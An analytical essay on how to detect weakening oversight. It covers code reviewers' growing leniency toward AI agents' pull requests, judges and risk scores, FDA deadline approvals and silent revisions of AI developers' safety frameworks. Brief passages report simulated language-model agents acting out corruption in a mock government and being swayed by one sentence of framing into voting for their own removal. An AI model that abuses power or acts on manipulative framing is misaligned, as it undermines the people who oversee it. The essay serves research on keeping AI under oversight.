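Small changes in wording can largely determine what such agents do. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery, write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Rehm varied what the ballot showed for one law that removed a member of the group. The law passed 8% of the time when the ballot's preview named the victim immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. In a related test, one sentence of framing raised agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

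People also respond to how a ballot describes a choice, but one sentence rarely changes nearly everyone's mind about their own survival. If one sentence can do this to agents, different instructions might change the corruption rates in the other study just as much. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru removed the political labels in extra runs with GPT-5 mini and saw the same broad pattern. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the labels, but they tested only one model and didn't test the rest of the wording.

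The larger difficulty is that these agents have no salary, career, friends or fear of prison, and they don't get tired. Pressure acts on reviewers, auditors and officials in real institutions through these things. The agents have also learned from a lot of text about governments, including stories of corrupt ones, and may be acting out what usually happens in such stories. And a run in the corruption study lasts a few dozen steps and counts as failed whether the abuse came at the start or the end, so the study measures whether oversight is weak rather than whether it weakens over time.

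Simulations are more convincing when they use the same agents as the real system. If a government plans to let language models review permits, a simulation with the same models, instructions and powers is close to a trial of that system. Researchers could fairly easily use one to test Peterson's theory that insiders learn which decisions will pass an automated review. They could let one agent resubmit a doubtful decision a hundred times and another only three times, then compare how often each gets it approved.

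For human institutions, simulations are better at producing ideas than at testing them. Researchers can rerun a simulated government with one rule changed, which is impossible with a real one, and then test the most interesting differences in a field experiment. They could also check how far to trust the method by simulating experiments whose results are already known. If it works, a simulation of the Gujarat experiment should show auditors reporting far more honestly once the industrial plants no longer choose them. However, the models' training data probably includes accounts of that study, so a fair test would use unpublished field experiments, and researchers would record the simulated results before the real ones come in.

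## What do the records of past decisions reveal?

Planted cases have to be arranged in advance, so they can't test oversight that has already happened. But most oversight leaves records that go back years, and an outsider can look through them for changes that nobody thought to measure at the time.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and objections | Whether reviewers let more through than before | Whether they were right to |
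| Time from submission to decision | Backlogs, and decisions that bunch before a deadline | How long anyone spent reading |
| Written comments | What the reviewer noticed and chose to mention | What the reviewer checked and found sound |
| Overrides | How often people set aside a decision by a machine or another person | Which of the two was right |
| Overruled objections | How often managers reject a concern that someone raised | Concerns that nobody raised or wrote down |

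Records of overruled objections are probably the most useful of these and the least often kept. If managers used to reject one objection in ten and now reject four in ten, the last step of correction has weakened, unless the objections have become worse. Records of approvals are far more common, but a change in the approval rate can come from either the reviewers or the cases, as the formula for the objection rate shows.

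### Four hundred code reviewers

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project. A reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes, and the website GitHub keeps a public record of this for open projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues studied pull requests that AI coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted over seven months of 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of them, for a total of 11,429 reviews, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

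The approval rate rose gradually between the two halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%. It was 27.9% in the first tenth of reviewers' experience and 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review, down from 1.01 to 0.79, and 28% fewer words. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

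Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the code was good. They may have had a growing backlog of reviews that were delayed but mostly ended in approval. Or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, made worse by workload. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as carefully. But these reviewers commented less, and those whose approval rates rose most cut their comments most.

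This argument has a serious weakness, because comments mainly record the problems a reviewer found. Someone who reads every line carefully and finds nothing wrong may write nothing. Suppose that approvals never came with comments and that all other reviews averaged 1.4. The rise in approvals would then cut the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, nearly the whole decline, even if reviewers were as careful as before. This assumption is extreme, since some approvals do come with comments, but it must explain part of the link between more approvals and fewer comments. A fairer test would compare comments only among reviews that asked for changes.

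We can't learn much from the longer delays either. Yu and colleagues interpreted them as more time in the queue and less time reading, but they had no measure of reading time.

Yu and colleagues used better controls. They also collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the agents' rate, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The agents' pull requests had not become shorter. When Yu and colleagues separated a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, more experience was associated with more approvals for 65% of reviewers, while a later date was associated with more approvals for only 46%.

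That last result suggests that the reviewers changed, and that better code is not the whole explanation. The result is somewhat shaky because experience and date rise together and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews. Even if it holds, it doesn't distinguish habit from justified trust, since people acquire both through experience. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and all four main agents received updates that year. It is well established that these reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that habituation explains the change better than justified trust does.

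### Fewer comments, but no worse

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 comments and did not find the increase in vagueness that one might expect if reviewers had stopped paying attention. It found no significant decline with experience in the variety of the vocabulary, the information per word, the number of references to specific code, or how often comments asked for something definite. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of reviewers' experience and 17.5 in the last.

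The second paper found the same rise in approvals, but it isn't an independent replication because it used the same 400 reviewers and shares two authors with the first. Its main contribution is the result on language. Together, the two papers show that reviewers wrote fewer comments of about the same quality. This could be because careful reviewers had less to complain about, or because reviewers approved some pull requests with little scrutiny and read the rest properly. The result therefore weakens the case for habituation without refuting it. Half the comments were no longer than 11 words, which leaves little room for them to get vaguer.

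Language also looks unpromising as an early warning. Changes in the approval rate helped to predict later changes in references to specific code, with little sign of the reverse. The paper found that software comparing the meaning of comments could tell a reviewer's later comments from earlier ones somewhat better than chance. But people's comments also change when they move to a different project, and software that can identify later comments can't necessarily identify careless ones.

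*Beyond Lexical Metrics* names as the cleanest test the defects found after a project has accepted the code. These would help a great deal, but their number depends on both how often agents write bugs and how often reviewers catch them. Suppose that 10% of pull requests have a serious bug and reviewers catch 60% of those. Out of 1,000 pull requests, 40 bugs get through. If the agents improve until only 6% of pull requests have a serious bug, while the reviewers' detection rate falls to 40%, 36 get through. The defect record would look slightly better even though the reviewers had become much worse at catching bugs.

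### Separating the reviewer from the cases

Both papers followed the same people over time, which avoids the common error of mistaking a change in team membership for a change in how reviewers decide. Suppose half a team approves 20% of cases and the other half approves 40%. If the stricter half leaves, the team's approval rate rises from 30% to 40%, although no reviewer's own rate has changed. Changes in the cases can still distort comparisons of each reviewer's earlier and later decisions, because everyone's later cases are also more recent.

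Comparing new and long-serving reviewers in the same month helps separate the effect of experience from changes in the code or the rules. Suppose newcomers approved 30% of cases in January. In July, a fresh group of newcomers approved 36%, and the January group approved 42%. Experience cannot explain the six-point rise between the two groups of newcomers, which probably reflects better code or a changed rule. The other six points of the January group's rise are the gap between veterans and newcomers in July. Studies of factory auditors who return to the same site rely on a similar comparison. This method can mislead if the strictest members of the January group quit before July, so it works best alongside a comparison of each reviewer's decisions over time.

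Veterans may also get different cases, such as harder ones. An organisation can prevent this by assigning cases at random, which makes the two groups' cases alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. Random assignment also makes the defect record much easier to interpret. If newcomers and veterans each review 1,000 randomly assigned pull requests, both groups receive about the same number of bugs. If 40 bugs then get past the newcomers and 60 get past the veterans, the veterans are catching fewer, and improvements in the agents can't explain the gap. This comes close to separating habit from justified trust, because veterans whose trust was justified would save time without missing more bugs.

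The shape of a change over time can also be evidence of its cause. Change-point detection methods search a series for dates when its average jumped. A sudden jump suggests an event, such as a new manager or a software update, while habituation should usually build up slowly. Adding more jumps always improves the fit, so analysts penalize each one. With 50 data points and a common penalty, another jump is worth including only if it reduces the unexplained variation by at least about 14%.

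The second code-review paper used such a method on the approval rate and found that a straight line described the rise better than a series of jumps. This doesn't establish that individual reviewers changed gradually, because the line is an average over 400 people. If each reviewer had abruptly stopped reading at a different point, some after 10 reviews and some after 50, the average would still have risen smoothly. The paper also lined reviews up by experience, so the effect of an update that reached everyone on the same day would have been spread across the series. To find both kinds of break, an analyst would have to search each busy reviewer's record separately, and then the whole group's record by date.

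### What a short trial misses

In an experiment, researchers can control who is exposed to a machine and when, which they can't do with records of past decisions. But a short experiment can't measure the habituation effect, which Wang and Baiocchi define as the difference between people who have had an algorithm's advice all along and people getting it for the first time.

At the first decision, nobody has had the advice before, so the effect of past advice is zero by definition. A trial in which each person uses the algorithm once can therefore measure how people react to something new, but not how they will treat it after a year.

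Even a long trial can misjudge the effect of advice. In a popular design, a coin toss determines for each decision whether the person sees the advice. Everyone then has advice only about half the time, so nobody is exposed to it as much as in real use. Suppose that advice immediately raises the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points, but constant exposure lowers it by 14 because people stop thinking for themselves. In real use, the algorithm would then lower the share by 4 points. If habituation is proportional to exposure, the coin-toss trial would capture only half of it and show a gain of 3 points (10 − 7). Wang and Baiocchi prove more generally that this design gives a biased answer whenever the quality of decisions steadily rises or falls with exposure.

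Their own "stepped double wedge" design avoids this bias by randomizing the starting and stopping times, but it needs more people. A trial with 12 periods has 24 schedules, including always getting the advice and never getting it, so it needs at least 24 people to fill each schedule once, and many more for a precise answer.

The method also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout. AI developers update their systems every few months, so a trial would have to freeze one version for its participants or finish between updates. Ordinary records cover long periods, but they mix the effect of experience with the effect of each update.

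### Judges who went back to old habits

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Release without cash bail became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could still depart from it. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail significantly at first, then gradually returned to their previous habits.

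The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67% under the law. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points, so the law achieved about a ninth of the possible increase. The median judge overruled the default in about two thirds of cases.

This is one of the better-documented cases of a corrective mechanism weakening, because the records cover the years before and after a known date and the written rule stayed in place. The weakening probably isn't unique to Kentucky. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied risk scores in felony sentencing and also found that judges appeared to use them less over time.

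It is harder to say whether the judges were wrong. Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased along with releases, so some judges may have adapted, going back to their old practice because they had seen the new one fail. Checking whether they were right would require knowing how the defendants they held would have behaved if released, but court records only show what happened after the decision each judge made.

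Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose two judges each receive 100 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 miss court, and the strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 miss court. The lenient judge's 20 additional releases then account for 7 missed dates, a rate of 35%, compared with 15% among the strict judge's 60. The strict judge is evidently detaining the riskier people, which would support overruling the score in those cases. If the additional releases had also missed court 15% of the time, the extra detention would have served little purpose. The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge did, which is never exactly true.

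### Drug approvals before the deadline

Records can also show how oversight responds to time pressure. Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no binding time limit for reviewing a new drug, and patients' groups and manufacturers complained that it was too slow. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting deadlines. Since 1997, these deadlines have been six months for the most important drugs and ten months for most others.

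Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain why deadlines could make drug approvals less safe. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and it can quickly cost the agency money, while the harm from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. They found that decisions piled up just before the deadline, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have later safety problems, such as a withdrawal or a severe new warning. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the final stage, when officials settle the warnings on the label, suffered most. They add that faster access to drugs could still outweigh the harm.

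The political scientist Daniel Carpenter published a first version of the study with two other colleagues in 2008. In that version, 14% of drugs approved near the deadline had safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA said that its approval dates differed from those in the study and that it could not reproduce the numbers. Its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, denied that the deadlines had any effect, saying "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready" (KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*).

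Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five of the FDA's most serious type of warning, but said the agency's records had missed many too. In his corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had received such warnings, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is roughly 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But the result depends on so few cases that disputes over approval dates could change it. If four of the 13 turned out to have been approved at another time, the rates would be 11% and 7%, and chance could easily explain the gap.

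The two sides may have defined "near the deadline" differently. An FDA deputy director said that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*), but only 28% of drugs were in that group in Carpenter's corrected figures.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also challenged the 2012 paper later, in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they considered errors and allowing for other differences between drugs, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so each side was defending its own work. Their point about other differences is strong. A drug with a doubtful safety record takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it is also more likely to cause problems after approval, even if nobody hurries. Drugs approved just after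 the deadline would make a good comparison, because their reviews were slow too. If haste causes the problems, these drugs should have fewer of them than drugs approved just before the deadline.

The evidence for bunching is stronger than the evidence for harm to safety, which remains plausible but unproven. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out an effect, particularly when it is based on a few dozen events.

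### What an AI developer would have to record

Outsiders could run most of these tests on an AI company's internal reviews if the company kept a suitable log. Each entry would cover one decision, such as whether to accept a training task, pass a safety evaluation or allow an agent's action.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A lasting pseudonym for each reviewer, and the date they started | Following the same person, and comparing new with long-serving reviewers |
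| How the case reached that reviewer | Finding the cases that a lottery assigned |
| The version of the AI system and of the rule | Telling changes in the cases or the standard from changes in the reviewer |
| When the case arrived, when the reviewer opened it and when they decided | Separating time in the queue from time available for reading |
| The planned release date, as it stood that day | Testing whether decisions change as a launch approaches |
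| The reviewer's own verdict and reasons, before any meeting | Seeing what reviewers detected and raised |
| The final decision, who made it and why | Counting overruled objections |
| Later failures, and the results of rechecks | Finding out who was right |

A company could assign a random fifth of its cases by lottery and send the rest to whoever knows the subject best. The lottery cases would have to include about 700 independent decisions in each group to reliably tell an approval rate of 30% from one of 37%. A busy review of training tasks could supply that many, but there are only a few major releases a year, so for those the log is useful mainly for reading individual decisions.

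Rechecks should cover random samples of both approvals and rejections. Developers have an advantage over courts here, because an examiner can still test rejected code or a rejected training task, while nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The examiners shouldn't know what the first reviewer decided, or they may defer to that decision.

The company must also be unable to change the log afterwards. It could send an outside evaluator a daily cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. The evaluator could then confirm years later that the log is unchanged, without having held any confidential material in the meantime. Before anyone analyses the data, the company and the evaluator should write down what counts as a decision near a deadline and what counts as a later failure, because Carpenter and the FDA disagreed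 about the records of both.

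## Can weakening be measured in published safety policies?

AI developers keep most records of their internal reviews private, but their safety frameworks are public, as are most earlier versions. Anyone can therefore compare what a company promised last year with what it promises now. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how these promises have changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the AI Seoul Summit, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Only seven of the twelve had issued more than one labelled version.

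### Matching old promises to new ones

Zhu started with every commitment in the older version, counting any statement that binds the company to a practice, with any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu then looked for each commitment's counterpart in the newer version, even if the company had moved or reworded it, and recorded whether the commitment was unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Finally, Zhu searched the newer version for additions.

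A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what it discloses, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, while renumbering is not. A commitment that gets stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened.

The last step is to ask what someone would learn from the developer's own account of the revision and nothing else. If that reader would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction, Zhu codes the change as announced. If the reader would learn only that this commitment, or commitments of this kind, had changed somehow, the change is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two rates:

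strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.0 contains examples of all three.

| Commitment in version 2.2 | What became of it | What Anthropic's announcement revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training until ASL-3 security is in place | Weakened: delay only in narrower circumstances | Announced: Anthropic explained that it was loosening its unilateral commitments |
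| Reassess a model after a fourfold rise in effective computing power | Weakened: a Risk Report every three to six months instead | Partly announced: the new schedule, but not the loss of the trigger |
| Keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | Silent |
| Plan security audits, including independent tests by expert attackers | Relocated: a more general passage in a compliance document | Silent |

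Of the 86 material changes in this revision, 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. The strict rate is (27 + 31) / 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86, or 31%.

These rates count every change equally, so dropping the pause counts the same as dropping the list. Anthropic explained the first change at great length, so a 67% strict rate doesn't mean it hid two thirds of what mattered. Outside experts could rate the importance of each change without knowing whether the company had announced it, and weighting the changes by those ratings might give a quite different rate.

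The result could also be worse. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, replaced the first version's commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.2 still included a narrower duty to pause training, but on this reading the best-known commitment in the industry had started to weaken sixteen months before Anthropic publicly gave it up.

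### Mostly weaker, often vaguely announced

Zhu traced twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Eight came with some account of the revision, and 64% of the 392 material changes in those pairs were silent by the strict standard (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% by the lenient one. The difference, about a third of all changes, consists of changes mentioned only in general remarks that leave the reader to find the details. Microsoft, for example, used to promise that every six months it would discuss how to improve its framework, and now promises to do so every twelve. It described this as "adjusting the update cadence". The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions, so they have no rate.

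Across all twelve pairs, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Weakenings were in the minority in three pairs: Google DeepMind's latest revision (38%), Meta's (46%) and one by xAI with only four changes to existing commitments. The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them Meta's. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings would drop to 48%. That is too generous, because a new commitment may promise very little, but the additions do mean that the 75% can't be read as three weakenings for every strengthening.

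Of the weakenings, 70% were silent, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, because an organisation that had lost track of its own edits would overlook improvements just as often. But on the lenient standard the rates are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers apparently mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe the weakenings more vaguely. Zhu does not infer intent, and suggests that changelog writers may just be keen on the new features.

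Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs. In the eighth, Anthropic's first revision, strengthenings were silent more often. The seven-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it sounds. In Anthropic's step to version 3.0, for example, 77% of weakenings were silent compared with 75% of strengthenings, and there were only four strengthenings.

Anthropic has also published marked-up versions, or redlines, for five of its revisions, though not for its largest, the step to 3.0. A redline shows every edit, so its silent revision rate is zero by definition. Zhu traced the step from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. A reader with only the changelog and version history would have missed two of them by the strict standard. This is one small revision, and Anthropic did not state anywhere, even in the redline, whether those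 two changes strengthened or weakened the policy.

Longer accounts did not leave much less unsaid. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words. DeepMind's account of its latest revision was only 358 words long but had the lowest strict rate of the eight, 48%. Developers who listed more separate items tended to leave less unsaid, but with only eight pairs, chance could easily produce that pattern.

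### One author and several copies of Claude

Zhu designed the study, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the first coding, and all the other coders were Claude models too. Their coding can show that the rules are clear enough for another reader to apply, but not that the rules capture what a careful person would see. Anthropic's models also helped to judge the company's own revisions, which account for 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing in the results suggests favouritism, since Anthropic's rates are in the middle of the range, but human coders would remove the doubt, and Zhu has released the materials they would need.

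Two Claude models that had not taken part in the earlier coding recoded a sample of fifty items. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. The models' alpha against the final codes was 0.92 or higher on whether a change was material and which way it went. It was about 0.6 on the most important question, whether the change was announced, partly announced or silent. That is below 0.667, usually the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

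When Zhu re-examined the disputed items, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced, while the strict rate only fell from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate evidently depends on how specific a general remark has to be before it counts. Both rates also depend on the unit of counting. If one commitment is split into three, a single vague sentence can leave three silent changes instead of one. Counting by section instead of by commitment gives a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%.

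Nobody knows whether these rates are unusual, because no one has calculated them for, say, bank rules or hospital protocols. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) has begun to classify how internet platforms tell users about changes to their terms, and this might eventually provide a comparison.

Readers may still notice a silent change. One of Zhu's model cases is a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework that exempts most fine-tuned versions of less capable models from additional safety measures. OpenAI's twelve-item changelog omits it. Within a day of publication, however, Fortune (2025) quoted a complaint by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The measure captures how much work the developer leaves to its readers, who examine some frameworks far more closely than others.

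### When the sentence and the practice part ways

Comparing policy texts can't show erosion directly, because a company's practice can change separately from its wording. Suppose a company promises "we will test every month" but manages only two tests a year. It then changes the promise to "we aim to test every quarter" and meets that target. Zhu's method would correctly record a weaker commitment, although the company now tests twice as often. The fines in SB-53 give companies a reason to promise less than they do in practice. Anthropic has gone further on outside review than its policy requires.

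A company's practice can also weaken before its written policy does. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model if it lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general statement that it would judge whether risks were acceptable. Comparing the texts would date the weakening to June 2026, but if Gallagher is right that the limit applied, xAI had already departed from it ten months earlier.

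When a company weakens a sentence in its published safety policy, outsiders lose something they could have held it to, whatever the company does internally.

### Three other yardsticks

| | What it looks at | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | One version of each framework | How much the text promises, against 65 criteria |
| The Midas Project's Watchtower | Policy edits and company conduct | Individual changes and alleged violations |
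| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What companies disclose | How many of 100 items they reveal |

Stelling and colleagues measure how much a framework promises, which the silent revision rate does not capture. A company could announce every change and still promise very little. Their criteria give less credit for discretionary wording, so scoring a framework again after a revision would detect some weakening. They did compare versions for the two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind's score fell, for instance, when its framework replaced three named internal councils that had a role in oversight with an "appropriate governance function". But a change outside the 65 criteria does not affect the score. Agreement between the two studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhu used examples from Stelling and colleagues to calibrate the coding.

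The Midas Project is a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns for stricter rules. Its Watchtower covers more than frameworks. For example, the project noticed that Anthropic had deleted from its website several voluntary commitments made with the Biden administration in 2023, apparently without announcing it (OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*). Watchtower also tracks companies' conduct, which none of the text-based measures can do. Gallagher, writing for the project, sees a consistent pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with a release. The pattern may be real, but a list of such cases can't show how often this happens unless it also includes releases that a company delayed to keep a commitment, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

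Some of the alleged violations also depend on how the policy is interpreted. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project read the policy as requiring safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act on their own for long periods. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the disagreement before the release.

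The Transparency Index's average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, conclude that the earlier progress has been reversed, but each year's score measures something slightly different. In 2024 companies could submit information they had never published, which explains much of the rise. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored four companies for the first time, all of them poorly. Without those four, the average would be about 49.

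Part of the decline is still real. Only 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74%. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used in training, but a year later it no longer did, though it still scored well. These individual items are better evidence of weakening than the average score because the questions stayed the same. However, they show only that companies disclosed less, which can happen without any change in their safety work.

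None of these three measures establishes which changes matter most, but expert panels can at least offer a judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index, a set of grades from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers' finding is in the same direction as Zhu's result on the promises that most people would consider most important.

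### A duty to list every change

California and the EU both have rules on how developers revise their frameworks. As Zhu summarises them, California's SB-53 requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification". The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their framework at least once a year, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days.

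A developer can meet either duty with a few general paragraphs. The strict rate was 60% for the three accounted revisions completed before SB-53 took effect in January 2026, and 67% for the five completed after it. These are too few revisions to show that the law failed, but there is no sign yet of improvement. Zhu found no account of xAI's revision of June 2026, which made 44 material changes. Whether SB-53 required an account depends partly on the undefined term.

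Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. This seems well worth doing, because the company knows what it edited and can list the changes with little effort, whereas every outsider now has to reconstruct them separately. A list would also help auditors, who otherwise tend to take the latest text as their standard and so unknowingly accept every earlier weakening. It would also make misleading summaries harder to write. DeepMind reported in 2025 that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its risk thresholds. One definition had referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but the new version referred to progress accelerating "from historical rates". A list entry quoting both phrases would have let readers judge whether the new definition was sharper.

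Zhu would accept a redline as meeting the duty, which is reasonable for small revisions but not for large ones. Only nine of the 69 commitments in Anthropic's version 2.2 reached version 3.0 without a material change, so a redline would have been mostly crossed-out text. For a rewrite on that scale, readers need a table showing the old and new wording, whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment, and the reason for it. Without the reasons, they can't tell adaptation from weakening. The developer would still decide which changes are material, and some changes both strengthen and weaken a commitment, but readers could compare the two texts and dispute the developer's choices.

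The duty would also have to cover the right documents. Anthropic complies with SB-53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a listing duty attached to that law might not have applied to version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework has an itemised changelog describing four versions, but when Zhu looked, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its hosting site, so nobody could check the entries. Developers should therefore have to keep old versions available and give any changed text a new version number. Meta left its framework's version number at 1.1 in March 2025 when it deleted the words "match or" from the scope, so that the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable ones.

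A listing duty, like the fines in SB-53, could lead companies to promise less, because a promise to act "as appropriate" can hardly be weakened. Any legal minimum for frameworks should therefore include specifics, such as numerical thresholds and a named person who decides.
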